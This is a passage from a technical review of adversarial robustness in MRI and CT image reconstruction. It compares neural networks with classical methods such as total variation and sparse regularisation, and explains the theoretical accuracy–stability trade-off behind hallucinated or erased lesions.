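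An image change r changes the measurements by Ar, although any part of r in the null space of A has no effect on them. A measurement change δ corresponds to an image change only if some r satisfies Ar = δ. In single-coil MRI, r = Aᴴδ always satisfies this equation, provided r may take complex values. For other scanners, such an r may not exist for every δ.

With several coils, many measurement perturbations match no possible change in the image. The 16-coil scanner described earlier records four times as many numbers as the image has unknowns, so perturbations of the form Ar span at most a quarter of the dimensions of the measurement space. Noise that affects only one coil usually does not have this form, because real tissue affects several coils at once.

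Even where a matching r exists, it may be much larger than δ. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (Raj, Bresler and Li, 2020) gives an example with two pixels and A = diag(1, s), where s is tiny. Changing the second pixel by ε changes the exact inverse's output by ε, but changing the second measurement by ε changes the output by ε/s, which may be enormous. A search limited to small image changes would miss this weakness.

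Raj and colleagues conclude that researchers should perturb the measurements, and add that doing so also covers errors in the forward model. If the scanner follows A′ instead of the assumed model A, the measurements for an image x are off by (A′ − A)x, which may not correspond to any change in the image. In MRI, inaccurate coil sensitivity maps would cause this kind of error.

Antun and colleagues mostly searched for perturbations of the image, because it is then easy to see whether the perturbed image still looks like the original. Such a search may miss harmful perturbations in their CT and 15-coil MRI tests, but not in their single-coil tests.

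### When the correct image changes too

If r is a real change in the patient, the scanner measures A(x + r) and the correct image is x + r. The error is therefore

f(A(x + r)) − (x + r)

and not f(A(x + r)) − x or f(A(x + r)) − f(Ax). Suppose r is the lesion from the earlier example, 4 × 4 pixels and 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, so that ‖r‖₂ = 1.2. Suppose also that the reconstruction is perfect everywhere else.

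| Reconstruction | Change in output | Distance from x | Distance from x + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the lesion | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Leaves the lesion out | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

A test that measures only the change in output would penalise the correct reconstruction and miss the erased lesion. For tiny perturbations, it hardly matters whether error is measured from x or from x + r, because the two distances differ by at most ‖r‖. If an artefact is 50 times as large as r, that difference is at most 2% of the artefact's size. Raj and colleagues measure error from x, so in their example they assign the exact inverse an error of ε even though it returns the correct image.

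Antun and colleagues insert visible details, such as card symbols and text, and check whether they appear in the reconstruction. Morshuis and colleagues rotate a knee scan by up to 5°, simulate the undersampled measurements and reconstruct the image. They then rotate the result back before comparing it with the original, so the rotation itself doesn't count as an error.

If δ is noise or an equipment fault, the patient hasn't changed and the correct image is still x. But when δ = Ar, the data from patient x with noise δ are identical to noiseless data from patient x + r. No software can distinguish the two cases from those measurements alone, so it can at best select the more plausible image.

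### Three attack objectives

An untargeted attack tries to cause as much damage as possible. The version in the preprint by Antun and colleagues looks for the r that maximises

½‖f(A(x + r)) − p‖₂² − (λ/2)‖r‖₂²

The reference p is either the original reconstruction f(Ax) or the true image x. The second term penalises large perturbations, with strength λ. The search starts from a small random r and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the objective. The random start is necessary when p = f(Ax), because the gradient is zero at r = 0 and r would never change.

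This objective doesn't fix the size of the perturbation. Antun and colleagues chose λ separately for each network, from 0.001 to 20. Their search has no stopping rule; they ran it for between 12 and 6,000 steps and stopped some runs early to get smaller perturbations. For AUTOMAP, changing p produced very different artefacts. The search therefore finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one.

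Genzel and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation directly. They search for the δ that maximises ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ η, repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the δ that produces the largest error. This lets them compare methods at the same perturbation size.

An untargeted attack causes damage wherever it is easiest, which may be in the fat around a knee joint where no radiologist is looking for a tear. Morshuis and colleagues therefore confine the objective to a region. They maximise

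‖S ⊙ (f(y + δ) − X)‖₂ subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ η‖yᵢ‖₂ for every coil i

X is the fully sampled image, S is a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The chosen regions are boxes that mark abnormalities in fastMRI scans. The objective counts only damage inside the region, but the perturbation can change any measured part of k-space, and every k-space value affects the whole image.

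A targeted attack asks for a particular false image. Buğday and colleagues draw the detail they want onto the network's own reconstruction, call the result t, and minimise

‖m ⊙ (f(y + δ) − t)‖₂²/|m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (f(y + δ) − f(y))‖₂²/|1 − m|

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The mask m marks where they drew the detail, and |m| is the number of pixels it contains. The first term rewards the false detail and the second penalises changes elsewhere. Because each term is an average over its own pixels, a short line counts as much as the rest of the scan. The attack needs no fully sampled reference. Buğday and colleagues used white lines but suggest that an attacker could paste a real meniscal tear onto a healthy knee. To erase a lesion, the attacker would paint it out of t.

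They treat a final objective value of about 10⁻⁸ or less as a sign of success, but whether it is one depends on the units of the pixel values. If pixel values were around 10⁻⁴, squared errors would be around 10⁻⁸ even if the line never appeared, so researchers also need to check the image itself.

A false detail in the reconstruction also doesn't prove that the network is fragile. An attacker could add a detail v by adding Av, the measurements v would produce, to the patient's data. Any accurate method would then show v, because the altered data match those of a patient who has it. The network is at fault only if a perturbation much smaller than Av has the same effect.

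### Amplification and the local Lipschitz constant

Amplification makes that comparison precise. Its largest possible value for measurement perturbations up to size ε is the local Lipschitz constant of f at y:

L(y, ε) = sup ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖₂/‖δ‖₂ over 0 < ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

A perturbation within the budget can therefore change the output by at most L(y, ε) × ε. The overview *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) measures robustness as the largest change in the output within a budget, and describes it as closely related to Lipschitz continuity. An attack that achieves an amplification of 30 proves that L is at least 30, but a failed attack doesn't put an upper limit on L.

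The constant also bounds the total error:

‖f(y + δ) − x‖₂ ≤ ‖f(y) − x‖₂ + L(y, ε) × ‖δ‖₂

The first term on the right is the error without the perturbation. A method needs both terms to be small. A method that returns the same grey image for every patient has L = 0 but is useless. *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (2022) derives L < 1 as a sufficient condition for stability, but a good method can fail this condition, as the following example shows.

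A classifier that answers "diseased" when a score reaches 0.5 can amplify a small change in that score without limit. At a score of 0.499, an increase of 0.001 flips the answer. If "healthy" counts as 0 and "diseased" as 1, the amplification is 1/0.001 = 1,000. At 0.49999, an increase of 0.00001 is enough, and the amplification is 100,000.

A scanner with A = diag(1, 0.1) measures the first pixel at full strength and the second at a tenth of that, so the image x = (0.5, 0.5) gives y = (0.5, 0.05). The exact inverse leaves the first measurement unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. Adding 0.001 to the first measurement therefore changes the image by 0.001, an amplification of 1, while adding it to the second changes the image by 0.01, an amplification of 10. For a general perturbation (a, b), the amplification is √(a² + 100b²)/√(a² + b²), which never exceeds 10 for any image.

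Perturbing the image differs from perturbing the measurements, because the reconstruction should change when the image does. If the second pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the second measurement rises by 0.001 and the exact inverse correctly returns 0.51. If noise adds the same 0.001 while the pixel stays at 0.5, the exact inverse still returns 0.51, which is wrong by 0.01. A less sensitive method could multiply the second measurement by 5 instead of 10. This would halve the error from noise, but it would reconstruct the original second pixel as 0.25 instead of 0.5.

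### Why researchers also test a classical method

In this example, the factor of 10 comes from the scanner. Any method that reconstructs every image exactly must have it, so an amplification of 10 would not indicate a flaw in the network, but an amplification of 500 would. Undersampled problems have no exact inverse to provide this benchmark, so Antun and colleagues ran a stable classical method on the same perturbed data in each of their tests. If the classical image is good, the data still contained the information and the error came from the network. If the classical image has the same artefact, the perturbation probably added the artefact to the data.

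Genzel and colleagues found a case of the second kind. They trained an unrolled network on images of random ellipses, and strong perturbations made it produce false ellipses. Total variation produced the same false ellipses from the same perturbed measurements. In a similar CT test, the artefacts were already visible after filtered back-projection, before the network was applied. The choice of measurements can also make reconstruction harder for every method. When Genzel and colleagues skipped whole lines of k-space instead of sampling along spokes, attacks produced line-shaped artefacts with both a network and total variation.

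The classical method has to be accurate enough for the comparison to be useful. A method that smooths heavily might hide the effect of a perturbation along with any small lesion, so researchers should check that it shows fine detail in the unperturbed scan.

A perturbation designed for a network is only a transferred attack when applied to a classical method. Darestani and colleagues tried each of their perturbations on all four methods in their study. Genzel and colleagues criticise Antun and colleagues for computing perturbations only against networks, and they attacked total variation directly. This is difficult because total variation's output is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula. They had to compute gradients through the solver's steps, which uses a lot of memory and accumulates numerical errors. To make this feasible, they ran fewer steps from a good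 starting point. If these shortcuts weakened the attack, they made total variation look more robust than it is.

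## Whether learned reconstruction is less stable than classical methods

The debate over the stability of learned reconstruction began in 2018 with limited-angle tomography, a difficult kind of CT. In *Some investigations on robustness of deep learning in limited angle tomography*, Huang, Würfl and colleagues (2018) showed that distorting a network's input could make small features disappear from the reconstructed image. Genzel and colleagues credit them with the first attempt to transfer adversarial attacks from classifiers to learned reconstruction.

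In limited-angle CT, the X-ray source can't travel all the way round the patient, so the sinogram is missing a range of directions. An edge in the body leaves a sharp trace in the data only if some measured ray runs along it, so edges with the wrong orientation leave almost no trace. Genzel and colleagues therefore consider the result narrow, because no method can robustly recover those parts of the image. They also object that the perturbations did not correspond to noise in the measurements. The question remains open even for limited-angle CT, since *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography* (2024) offers a mathematical explanation of why deep learning is robust there.

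### Six networks and three tests

Antun and colleagues examined the question more generally by testing six published networks that performed well and differed in design, sampling and training images. They ran the three tests described earlier, using tiny perturbations, inserted card symbols and letters, and a higher sampling rate. A dash in the table means the main article gives no result.

| Network | Scanner and sampling | Training images | Tiny perturbations | Inserted details | More measurements |
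|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Single-coil MRI, 60% | Brains, with noise added | Failed | Passed | Cannot accept them |
| DAGAN | Single-coil MRI, 20% | Brains | – | Failed (heavy blurring) | Got worse |
| Deep MRI | Single-coil MRI, 33% | Hearts | Failed | Passed | Improved |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views | Ellipses only | – | Failed (all details lost) | Got much worse |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 views | Patients' CT scans | Failed, less severely | – | Got worse |
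| MRI-VN | 15-coil MRI, 15% | Knees | Failed | Partly failed | No improvement |

Deep MRI, an unrolled network, failed the first test badly and passed the other two. The researchers computed three perturbations of increasing size for it, all nearly invisible in the original image. The largest distorted the reconstruction so severely that a radiologist would reject it at once. The smallest produced an artefact that a radiologist could mistake for anatomy, which is more dangerous. The network still reproduced the symbols and letters clearly, even though its training images contained nothing like them and the test used only 25% sampling.

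Antun and colleagues observe that networks that are very stable on one of these two tests tend to be very unstable on the other. This makes some sense, because a network that faithfully shows unfamiliar details has to respond to small differences in the data, and some of those differences will be noise. Gottschling and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how such instability arises.

AUTOMAP failed differently. The researchers drew a small heart on a brain scan and added four perturbations of increasing strength to the measurements. The heart faded and then vanished, while the rest of the image filled with what looked like ordinary scanner noise. Radiologists often see noisy MRI scans, so they would have little reason to suspect that the reconstruction had lost a detail.

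Antun and colleagues also tested whether such failures could happen by accident. They took the smallest Deep MRI perturbation and added random noise with a quarter of its ℓ2 size, and the artefact remained. Harmful perturbations therefore occur in clusters rather than as isolated points, and the researchers infer that the probability of meeting one is above zero. In so many dimensions, that probability could still be tiny. With 16,384 measurements, random noise of the same total size as a harmful perturbation typically has a component along it only 1/128 as large, so scanner noise alone will practically never reproduce a particular one. There may be very many harmful perturbations, however, and the researchers worry more about noise combined with patient movement or faulty equipment, which is not random in the same way. They don't estimate how often this would happen.

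The test with more measurements has the most direct practical consequence. Philips scanners with compressed sensing let the operator change the undersampling for every scan, and classical methods produce a better image when given extra data. But the images from four of the five networks that could accept extra data got worse or stopped improving. A manufacturer might therefore need to train and test a separate network for every combination of sampling pattern, sampling rate and image size, perhaps hundreds in all. The failure on inserted details is less alarming for Ell 50, since it was trained only on ellipses.

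In each test of tiny perturbations, a classical method based on sparse regularisation still produced a good image from the perturbed data. The data therefore contained the necessary information, and the network had failed to use it. The tests don't prove that the classical method is stable, because Antun and colleagues computed every perturbation against a network and never searched for one that would harm the classical method. The main article also shows the perturbations as pictures without stating their sizes, so other researchers can't easily compare its results with their own.

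### Attacks tailored to total variation

Genzel and colleagues added the missing test of a classical method. They trained more than 25 networks and attacked total variation with the same kind of search that they used on the networks. They raised the limit on the perturbation's relative ℓ2 size until the images from total variation looked unacceptable. Their main imaging tests simulated single-coil MRI with about 17% sampling along radial lines, using 50 images of random ellipses and 30 fastMRI knee images.

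The table gives the average relative error, in per cent, for total variation, a U-Net that cleans up the zero-filled image, and an unrolled network with eight rounds.

| Images and perturbation | Total variation | U-Net | Unrolled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ellipses:* none | 0.44 | 2.94 | 1.45 |
| Adversarial, 0.5% | 2.51 | 4.27 | 2.81 |
| Adversarial, 1% | 4.34 | 5.70 | 4.21 |
| Adversarial, 3% | 9.96 | 10.88 | 9.37 |
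| Adversarial, 8% | 20.72 | 20.41 | 18.98 |
| Random noise, 8% | 5.52 | 3.72 | 2.50 |
| *Knees:* none | 8.39 | 8.18 | 7.08 |
| Adversarial, 1% | 10.34 | 8.67 | 7.67 |
| Adversarial, 2.5% | 12.96 | 9.84 | 9.20 |
| Random noise, 2.5% | 8.65 | 8.27 | 7.22 |

Total variation suits ellipses almost perfectly, because they consist of nearly flat regions with sharp borders. It beats both networks when the perturbation is tiny, but the unrolled network overtakes it at a perturbation size of about 1%. The plain U-Net does worse than total variation until the largest perturbation size. This fits the theoretical argument in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* that networks are imprecise when there is hardly any noise but cope well when there is a lot.

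On knee images, where real anatomy fits the assumptions of total variation less well, the networks did clearly better. At a perturbation budget of 2.5%, total variation's error rose by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the U-Net and 2.1 for the unrolled network. In a test on handwritten digits, a 10% budget raised total variation's error from 15% to 51% and the unrolled network's from 2.5% to 18%.

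Genzel and colleagues conclude that standard networks can be as robust as total variation without any special defence. They also say that the gap between adversarial and random noise is comparable for the two kinds of method. This is true in percentage points. At 8% on ellipses, the adversarial error exceeds the random-noise error by 15.2 points for total variation and 16.5 for the unrolled network. But the adversarial error is 3.8 times the random-noise error for total variation and 7.6 times for the unrolled network. Networks handle random noise so well that tests with it are an especially poor guide to their worst case.

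The attacks also damaged the two kinds of reconstruction differently. Total variation smeared fine detail into patches, which the paper compares to an oil painting. The networks kept their images sharp, and in the MRI test on ellipses their errors were almost imperceptible up to a budget of 3%. At larger budgets, the networks added false ellipses to the ellipse images and small vessel-like structures to the fat around the knee, though the centre of the joint stayed mostly intact. The networks' images had smaller ℓ2 errors, but a radiologist who can see that an image is smeared may not notice that a vessel is false.

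In two tests, the search for perturbations was shorter against total variation than against the networks, which favours total variation. For the ellipses, it took 250 steps against total variation and 1,000 against the networks, and in a CT test it took 15 steps against total variation and 500 against a network. A longer search might have found worse perturbations for total variation. On knee images, where the search took 250 steps against every method, total variation did worse than the networks.

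### Raw data from several coils

In that study, Genzel and colleagues simulated the knee measurements by computing the Fourier transforms of finished images and keeping some of the values. Darestani and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, used raw 15-coil k-space data from ten fastMRI knee scans, at an acceleration of 4. They compared a U-Net, VarNet, sparse regularisation with wavelets, and ConvDecoder, which is an untrained network. For each patient, an algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them until ConvDecoder's output image matches that patient's measurements. The method relies only on the tendency of such networks to produce natural-looking images and uses no earlier scans.

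To attack sparse regularisation, they avoided computing gradients through its solver. Instead they searched for a perturbation δ and a candidate image u together, by minimising

½‖Au − (Ax + δ)‖₂² + λ‖Hu‖₁ − β‖u − x‖₂²

where x is the true image, H is the wavelet transform and β sets the strength of the attack. The first two terms are the ordinary objective of sparse regularisation, applied to the perturbed data. The third rewards distance from the true image. The search therefore moves the data, within the budget, towards those of a wrong image that is still sparse. The researchers then discarded u, kept δ and ran the normal reconstruction on the perturbed measurements.

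They used relative ℓ2 budgets of up to 8% and tried each perturbation on all four methods. Every method did badly on perturbations made for it. Perturbations made for the U-Net did only mild harm to sparse regularisation, as Antun and colleagues had found, but those made for sparse regularisation also did only mild harm to the U-Net. If Antun and colleagues had attacked only the classical method, they could have concluded that networks are the stable ones. Replacing wavelets with two other sparse descriptions of the image made little difference.

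Darestani and colleagues also examined small details and unfamiliar data, which relate to the other two tests in the 2020 study. On 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, they measured the error only inside the marked regions. VarNet reconstructed these small abnormalities most accurately, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and, in last place, the classical method, sparse regularisation. The ranking was the same for overall image quality.

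All four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM when tested on knee scans from a different collection, and also when trained or tuned on knees and tested on brains. The classical method lost accuracy because engineers choose λ to suit a particular set of images. The similar averages hide the fact that VarNet performed poorly on the new knee scans, which had a different resolution in k-space, until the researchers adjusted the data by hand. This supports the worry that networks depend on the exact measurements they trained on.

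Parallel imaging has a weakness of its own. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked CG-SENSE, a method that finds the image whose predicted coil readings best fit the real ones. Without a regulariser, it computes

x̂ = (AᴴA)⁻¹Aᴴy

The inverse is sensitive to small perturbations because the coils' readings overlap. Some image changes barely alter those readings, so the inverse has to amplify small differences to recover them. Zhang and colleagues perturbed 15-coil knee data from fastMRI, at an acceleration of 4, with a single gradient step that changed each pixel of the zero-filled image by up to 1/255 of the image's peak brightness. CG-SENSE visibly failed. GRAPPA, which estimates missing k-space values from their neighbours, and a multi-coil form of compressed sensing also visibly failed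 when given a version of the same perturbation.

GRAPPA and compressed sensing failed under what was only a transferred attack, so a perturbation made for them might do even more harm.

However, Zhang and colleagues perturbed the zero-filled image Aᴴy, not the measurements. Suppose the scanner's measurement shrinks some pattern in the image to a tenth of its ℓ2 size. Applying Aᴴ shrinks it by another factor of ten, so the inverse has to enlarge it a hundredfold. A change of 1/255 in the zero-filled image then becomes a change of 100/255, or 39% of peak brightness. But causing that change in the zero-filled image requires a change in the measurements with ten times the ℓ2 size, so the amplification relative to the raw data is only 10. CG-SENSE is sensitive here, but less so than the invisible perturbation suggests. Zhang and colleagues show example images but give no error figures.

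Unrolled networks contain the same physics. When Zhang and colleagues attacked one and passed the perturbed input through its components separately, a single data-consistency step visibly degraded the image, while a single learned component barely changed it. In that network, at least, the attack worked mainly through the data-consistency steps, which are not trained.

### Bright spikes in total-variation images

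In the ellipse experiment at the 8% budget, total variation had a larger ℓ2 error than the U-Net and the unrolled network, but a better SSIM of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the unrolled network and 0.85 for the U-Net. Genzel and colleagues explain that the attack on total variation produced isolated bright points, to which SSIM is less sensitive.

In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) tried to produce localized artifacts. They argue that a misdiagnosis is more likely to come from one local anomaly than from poor overall quality. Using code from an earlier study, they changed the objective to count only the error inside a disc of radius 5 pixels. They repeated the search for each disc on an 8 × 8 grid and kept the perturbation that produced the largest error at any single pixel. They tested 50 ellipse images with perturbation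 limits from 0.5% to 10%.

With perturbed data, total variation produced spikes far brighter than anything in the original image. Alaifari and colleagues measured amplification as the spike's height divided by the largest pixel value in the zero-filled image of the perturbation. This ratio averaged close to the undersampling factor at every perturbation budget. It was about 9.4 when the scanner sampled 11% of k-space, 6.0 at 17% and 3.1 at 32%.

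They trace this to the theory of compressed sensing itself. For example, a single bright pixel contains every wave pattern in equal strength, so sampling one sixth of the patterns leaves it at one sixth of its true height in the zero-filled image. An image of ellipses with one extra bright pixel is still mostly flat, so total variation recovers it accurately and restores the pixel's full height. An attacker who adds the measurements of a pixel of height 6 therefore adds a visible pixel of height 1 to the zero-filled image, and total variation raises it to 6. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.3, this requires a perturbation budget of roughly 3%.

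In the ℓ2 norm, the same spike is only √6 ≈ 2.4 times as large as the perturbation. Attacks on total error did at least as well by spreading the error out, so maximising ℓ2 error does little to favour spikes.

This is arguably not a fault in total variation, because the attacker has in effect added the spike's own measurements, and any method that can recover a single bright pixel must show it. Alaifari and colleagues describe this as the negative counterpart of the guarantee of exact recovery. They call the spikes toy artefacts, since no radiologist would mistake a point several times brighter than the rest of the scan for a lesion, but they expect the attack to extend to more realistic features.

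The same attack was much less effective against two networks from the earlier study once the budget exceeded 1%. Both networks had trained on noisy measurements, and Alaifari and colleagues note that this kind of training makes a network worse at recovering features that its training images lacked. Such a network might therefore remove a real spike as well as one added by an attacker.

### Why the results conflict

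Much of the disagreement arises because researchers attacked different methods. The table shows what happened when researchers tested perturbations designed for one kind of method on the other.

| Study | Made for a network, tried on a classical method | Made for a classical method, tried on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | No visible effect | Not tested |
| Genzel and colleagues, ellipses | Same false ellipses | Did not transfer |
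| Darestani and colleagues | Mild effect | Mild effect |
| Alaifari and colleagues | Transferred | Did not transfer |

The left-hand results differ partly because the perturbations differ in size. Antun and colleagues used perturbations that were almost invisible in the image and too faint to contain a recognisable false structure. The false ellipses appeared with perturbations of up to 8%, which is large enough for the altered data to contain real traces of extra ellipses that any accurate method should show. Failure under such large perturbations may therefore reflect the data more than the network, unlike failure under tiny ones.

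The networks also trained differently. When engineers make training data by deleting part of a full scan, the remaining measurements match the target image exactly, noise included, so the network never trains on measurements that are slightly wrong. Mathematicians call this an inverse crime. Genzel and colleagues avoided it by adding fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training, and they trained some networks without the added noise for comparison. On handwritten digits, the unrolled network's error rose sharply at an adversarial budget of around 15% if it had trained without noise, but not if it had trained with it. In CT, at a budget of just 1%, a U-Net trained without noise magnified distortions that were barely visible in its input.

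That second result is especially useful because the U-Net follows the same published design as Ell 50 and Med 50. With the design held constant, training with noise made a clear difference, so a lack of noise plausibly explains the instability and adding it could plausibly help. But a lack of noise can't be the whole explanation. Genzel and colleagues write that the networks in the 2020 study don't seem to have been trained with noise, but AUTOMAP was, and it still failed. Perhaps it had too little noise, or noise can't make up for a design that has to learn the Fourier transform from examples.

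How stable a method looks also depends on how researchers measure error. On ellipses at the 8% budget, total variation has a higher ℓ2 error than the unrolled network but a better SSIM. Under the attack of Alaifari and colleagues, total variation has a larger maximum error than two other networks. These metrics don't measure whether a false structure looks like disease. Antun and colleagues judged the images by eye, which can catch such a structure but makes it hard to say how much worse one method is than another.

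Simulated data also leave out a source of instability. In a single-coil simulation, the sampled Fourier values are independent of one another and none needs magnifying, so data-consistency steps are harmless. With real coils, these steps may introduce instability. This could explain why the unrolled network was the most robust method in the simulated tests, while VarNet, also an unrolled network, appeared the most sensitive of four methods on raw 15-coil data. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

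Finally, the studies tested networks of different ages. The six in the 2020 study were published in 2017 and 2018, while VarNet was among the best available in 2021. Newer networks are more accurate, but VarNet's results don't suggest that more accurate networks are more stable under attack. Buğday and colleagues, who attacked more recent designs in 2026, still call state-of-the-art networks highly unstable.

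The 2024 review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones. That seems right for the two families overall, but experiments show large differences within each family. Some published networks fail under invisible perturbations, while others withstand attacks that ruin a total-variation image.

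### Diffusion models and other learned priors

All the trained networks in these comparisons turn measurements into an image in one fixed sequence of steps. Neither Genzel and colleagues nor Darestani and colleagues tested generative methods. Genzel and colleagues expected these methods to be about as robust as the networks they tested, because more of the computation follows known physics. The multi-coil results weaken that argument, since the physics-based computation was the sensitive part in those tests. Darestani and colleagues suggested that later robustness studies include generative methods.

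Diffusion models are harder to test fairly with adversarial attacks. Because they start from random noise, two runs on identical measurements can give different images. Comparing a single run with the perturbation to a single run without it therefore doesn't show how much of the difference the perturbation caused. Fixing the random starting point solves this, but the resulting perturbation may work only for that starting point. Averaging over many starting points gives a more general attack but takes far more computation.

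Each gradient also has to pass through every denoising step, the same difficulty that forced Genzel and colleagues to shorten the solver for total variation. A shortened attack could make a diffusion model look robust when it isn't. The usual measure would also miss a perturbation that left each image plausible but made a false lesion appear in 40% of runs instead of 1%, so a proper test would compare the distribution of images before and after the attack.

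### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers need to attack every method directly, using a similar number of steps and random starts for each. They should then try each perturbation on all the other methods, as Darestani and colleagues did, to help separate a weakness in one method from a false structure in the data. The limits on perturbation size should apply to the measurements and include sizes close to the scanner's real noise. Testing random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage depends on how the perturbation was chosen.

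The comparison also depends on tuning. Genzel and colleagues used the true images to choose the best λ for total variation at each noise level, while each network kept the same weights throughout. No hospital could tune λ that way, so their comparison favors total variation. Zhang and colleagues kept all settings unchanged when they added the perturbation. Either choice is defensible, but a classical method can look much better under one than under the other.

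A comparison should also report each method's error without an attack, since a method whose error rises only slightly under attack is still of little use if that error was already large. The largest local error would catch spikes that an average can hide, and a radiologist could judge whether a false structure looks like disease. The final tests should use raw multi-coil data and the sampling patterns that hospitals use, since coils and sampling patterns affect every method.

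Even then, a ranking would be provisional. In the plots of Darestani and colleagues, ConvDecoder looks slightly more robust than the U-Net and sparse regularisation, and VarNet slightly less. They warn against using the plots to rank the methods, because the search may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. For a linear method, such as the CG-SENSE formula above, the largest possible amplification is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns measurements into an image, so anyone with the matrix can calculate it exactly. For total variation and neural networks, an attack gives only a lower limit on the largest amplification.

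## Why recovering nearly indistinguishable images makes a method unstable

If a reconstruction method accurately recovers two images that look different but produce almost the same measurements, it must greatly amplify some small change in those measurements. Gottschling and colleagues proved a lower limit on this amplification that requires no attack and holds for every method, learned or classical.

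This instability appears even with a two-pixel image and one measurement. Let A = [1, 0.01], so that the measurement is the first pixel plus a hundredth of the second. The image (1, 0) gives a measurement of 1, and the image (1, 1) gives 1.01. A method that recovers both exactly must raise the second pixel from 0 to 1 when the measurement rises by 0.01, which amplifies the change by a factor of 100. Noise of 0.01 can therefore make the method return one image when the scanner measured the other.

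### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that a method f recovers two images x and x′ to within some η > 0, and that their measurements differ by at most η:

‖f(Ax) − x‖ < η,  ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖ < η  and  ‖Ax − Ax′‖ ≤ η

Then for every ε ≥ η,

L(Ax, ε) ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η

where L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest amplification of any perturbation up to size ε. This is the bound in the 2023 revision of the paper. The 2020 version divided by ε instead, which gives a weaker result when ε is larger than η.

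The proof goes from x to x′ by way of the two reconstructions. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖

The first and last terms on the right are each smaller than η, so the middle term is larger than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. This term is how much the output changes when the perturbation δ = Ax′ − Ax changes the input from Ax to Ax′. Since δ is no larger than η, dividing the change in output by the size of δ gives the bound. If the two images have identical measurements, then δ = 0 and the two outputs are the same, so ‖x − x′‖ is below 2η. The bound is then negative and places no restriction on f.

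The proof uses only the output of f at two points, so it applies equally to a U-Net, an unrolled network and total variation.

The theorem uses the same η for the errors and for the gap between the measurements, which keeps the statement short but makes it less precise. If the errors are at most a and the measurements differ by d, the same argument gives an amplification of at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2a)/d. In the two-pixel example, the theorem with η = 0.01 gives 98, while this version, with a = 0 and d = 0.01, gives the exact value of 100.

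### A tumour that barely reaches the data

Gottschling and colleagues give an example in which two images differ by a tumour with an ℓ2 norm of 0.4. The tumour's measurements have a norm of about 0.0056, so about 0.02% of its energy reaches the data. A method that recovers both images exactly must have an amplification of at least 0.4/0.0056, or about 71. Even if it makes an error of 0.1 on each image, its amplification must be at least about 36.

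The rest of the theorem concerns false detail. We assume that f recovers both x and x + z to within η, where x is the healthy image and z is the tumour.

- To invent the tumour, add the noise e = Az to the healthy patient's data. The method receives Ax + Az, which is exactly what a patient with the tumour would produce, and returns an image within η of x + z.
- To erase the tumour, add e = −Az to the data of the patient who has it. The method receives Ax and returns an image within η of x.

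In both cases the noise has a norm of 0.0056 and the error is about 0.4. The noise is the signal that the tumour contributes to the measurements, so no software could detect the noise from these data alone. The perturbations of Antun and colleagues differ in this respect, and a classical method withstood them.

A stable method can still invent or erase a tumour. Suppose that f recovers the image with the tumour exactly and never amplifies a change in the data by more than a factor of 5. Removing the tumour changes the data by 0.0056, so it changes the output by at most 0.028, or 7% of the tumour's norm. The healthy patient's reconstruction therefore still shows nearly the whole tumour, even without noise or an attack. Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer, and it requires the method to perform too well on only one image. If the stable method recovers the healthy image exactly,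 it erases nearly all of the tumour from the image of the patient who has it.

### The accuracy–stability trade-off

One inequality contains all these cases. If a method amplifies changes by at most L, its errors on the two images satisfy

error on x + error on x′ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − L × ‖Ax − Ax′‖

For the tumour, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 0.0056L, which is 0.394 when L = 1, 0.344 when L = 10 and 0.12 when L = 50. A designer can choose how to divide the error between the two patients, but can reduce the total below these values only by allowing more amplification.

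This table shows the choices in full for the two-pixel scanner. Each row gives a different method's formula for the image it returns from a measurement y.

| Method f(y) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 100(y − 1)) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 100 |
| (y, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) | 1 |
| (y − 0.01, 1) | (0.99, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (y − 0.005, 0.5) | (0.995, 0.5) | (1.005, 0.5) | 1 |

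The first method is accurate and unstable. The second always erases the detail in the second pixel, the third always invents it, and the fourth reconstructs both patients' images with the same detail at half its true strength.

Ordinary training favours a method that recovers both images. If the training data contain both and no added noise, the training loss reaches zero only when the method recovers both exactly. Gottschling and colleagues therefore warn that standard training may encourage instability and hallucinations.

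Adding noise to the training measurements changes which method is best. Suppose the two images are equally common and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The method with the smallest average squared error then returns (1, p), where p is the probability, given y, that the patient has the second image:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.01(y − 1.005)/σ²))

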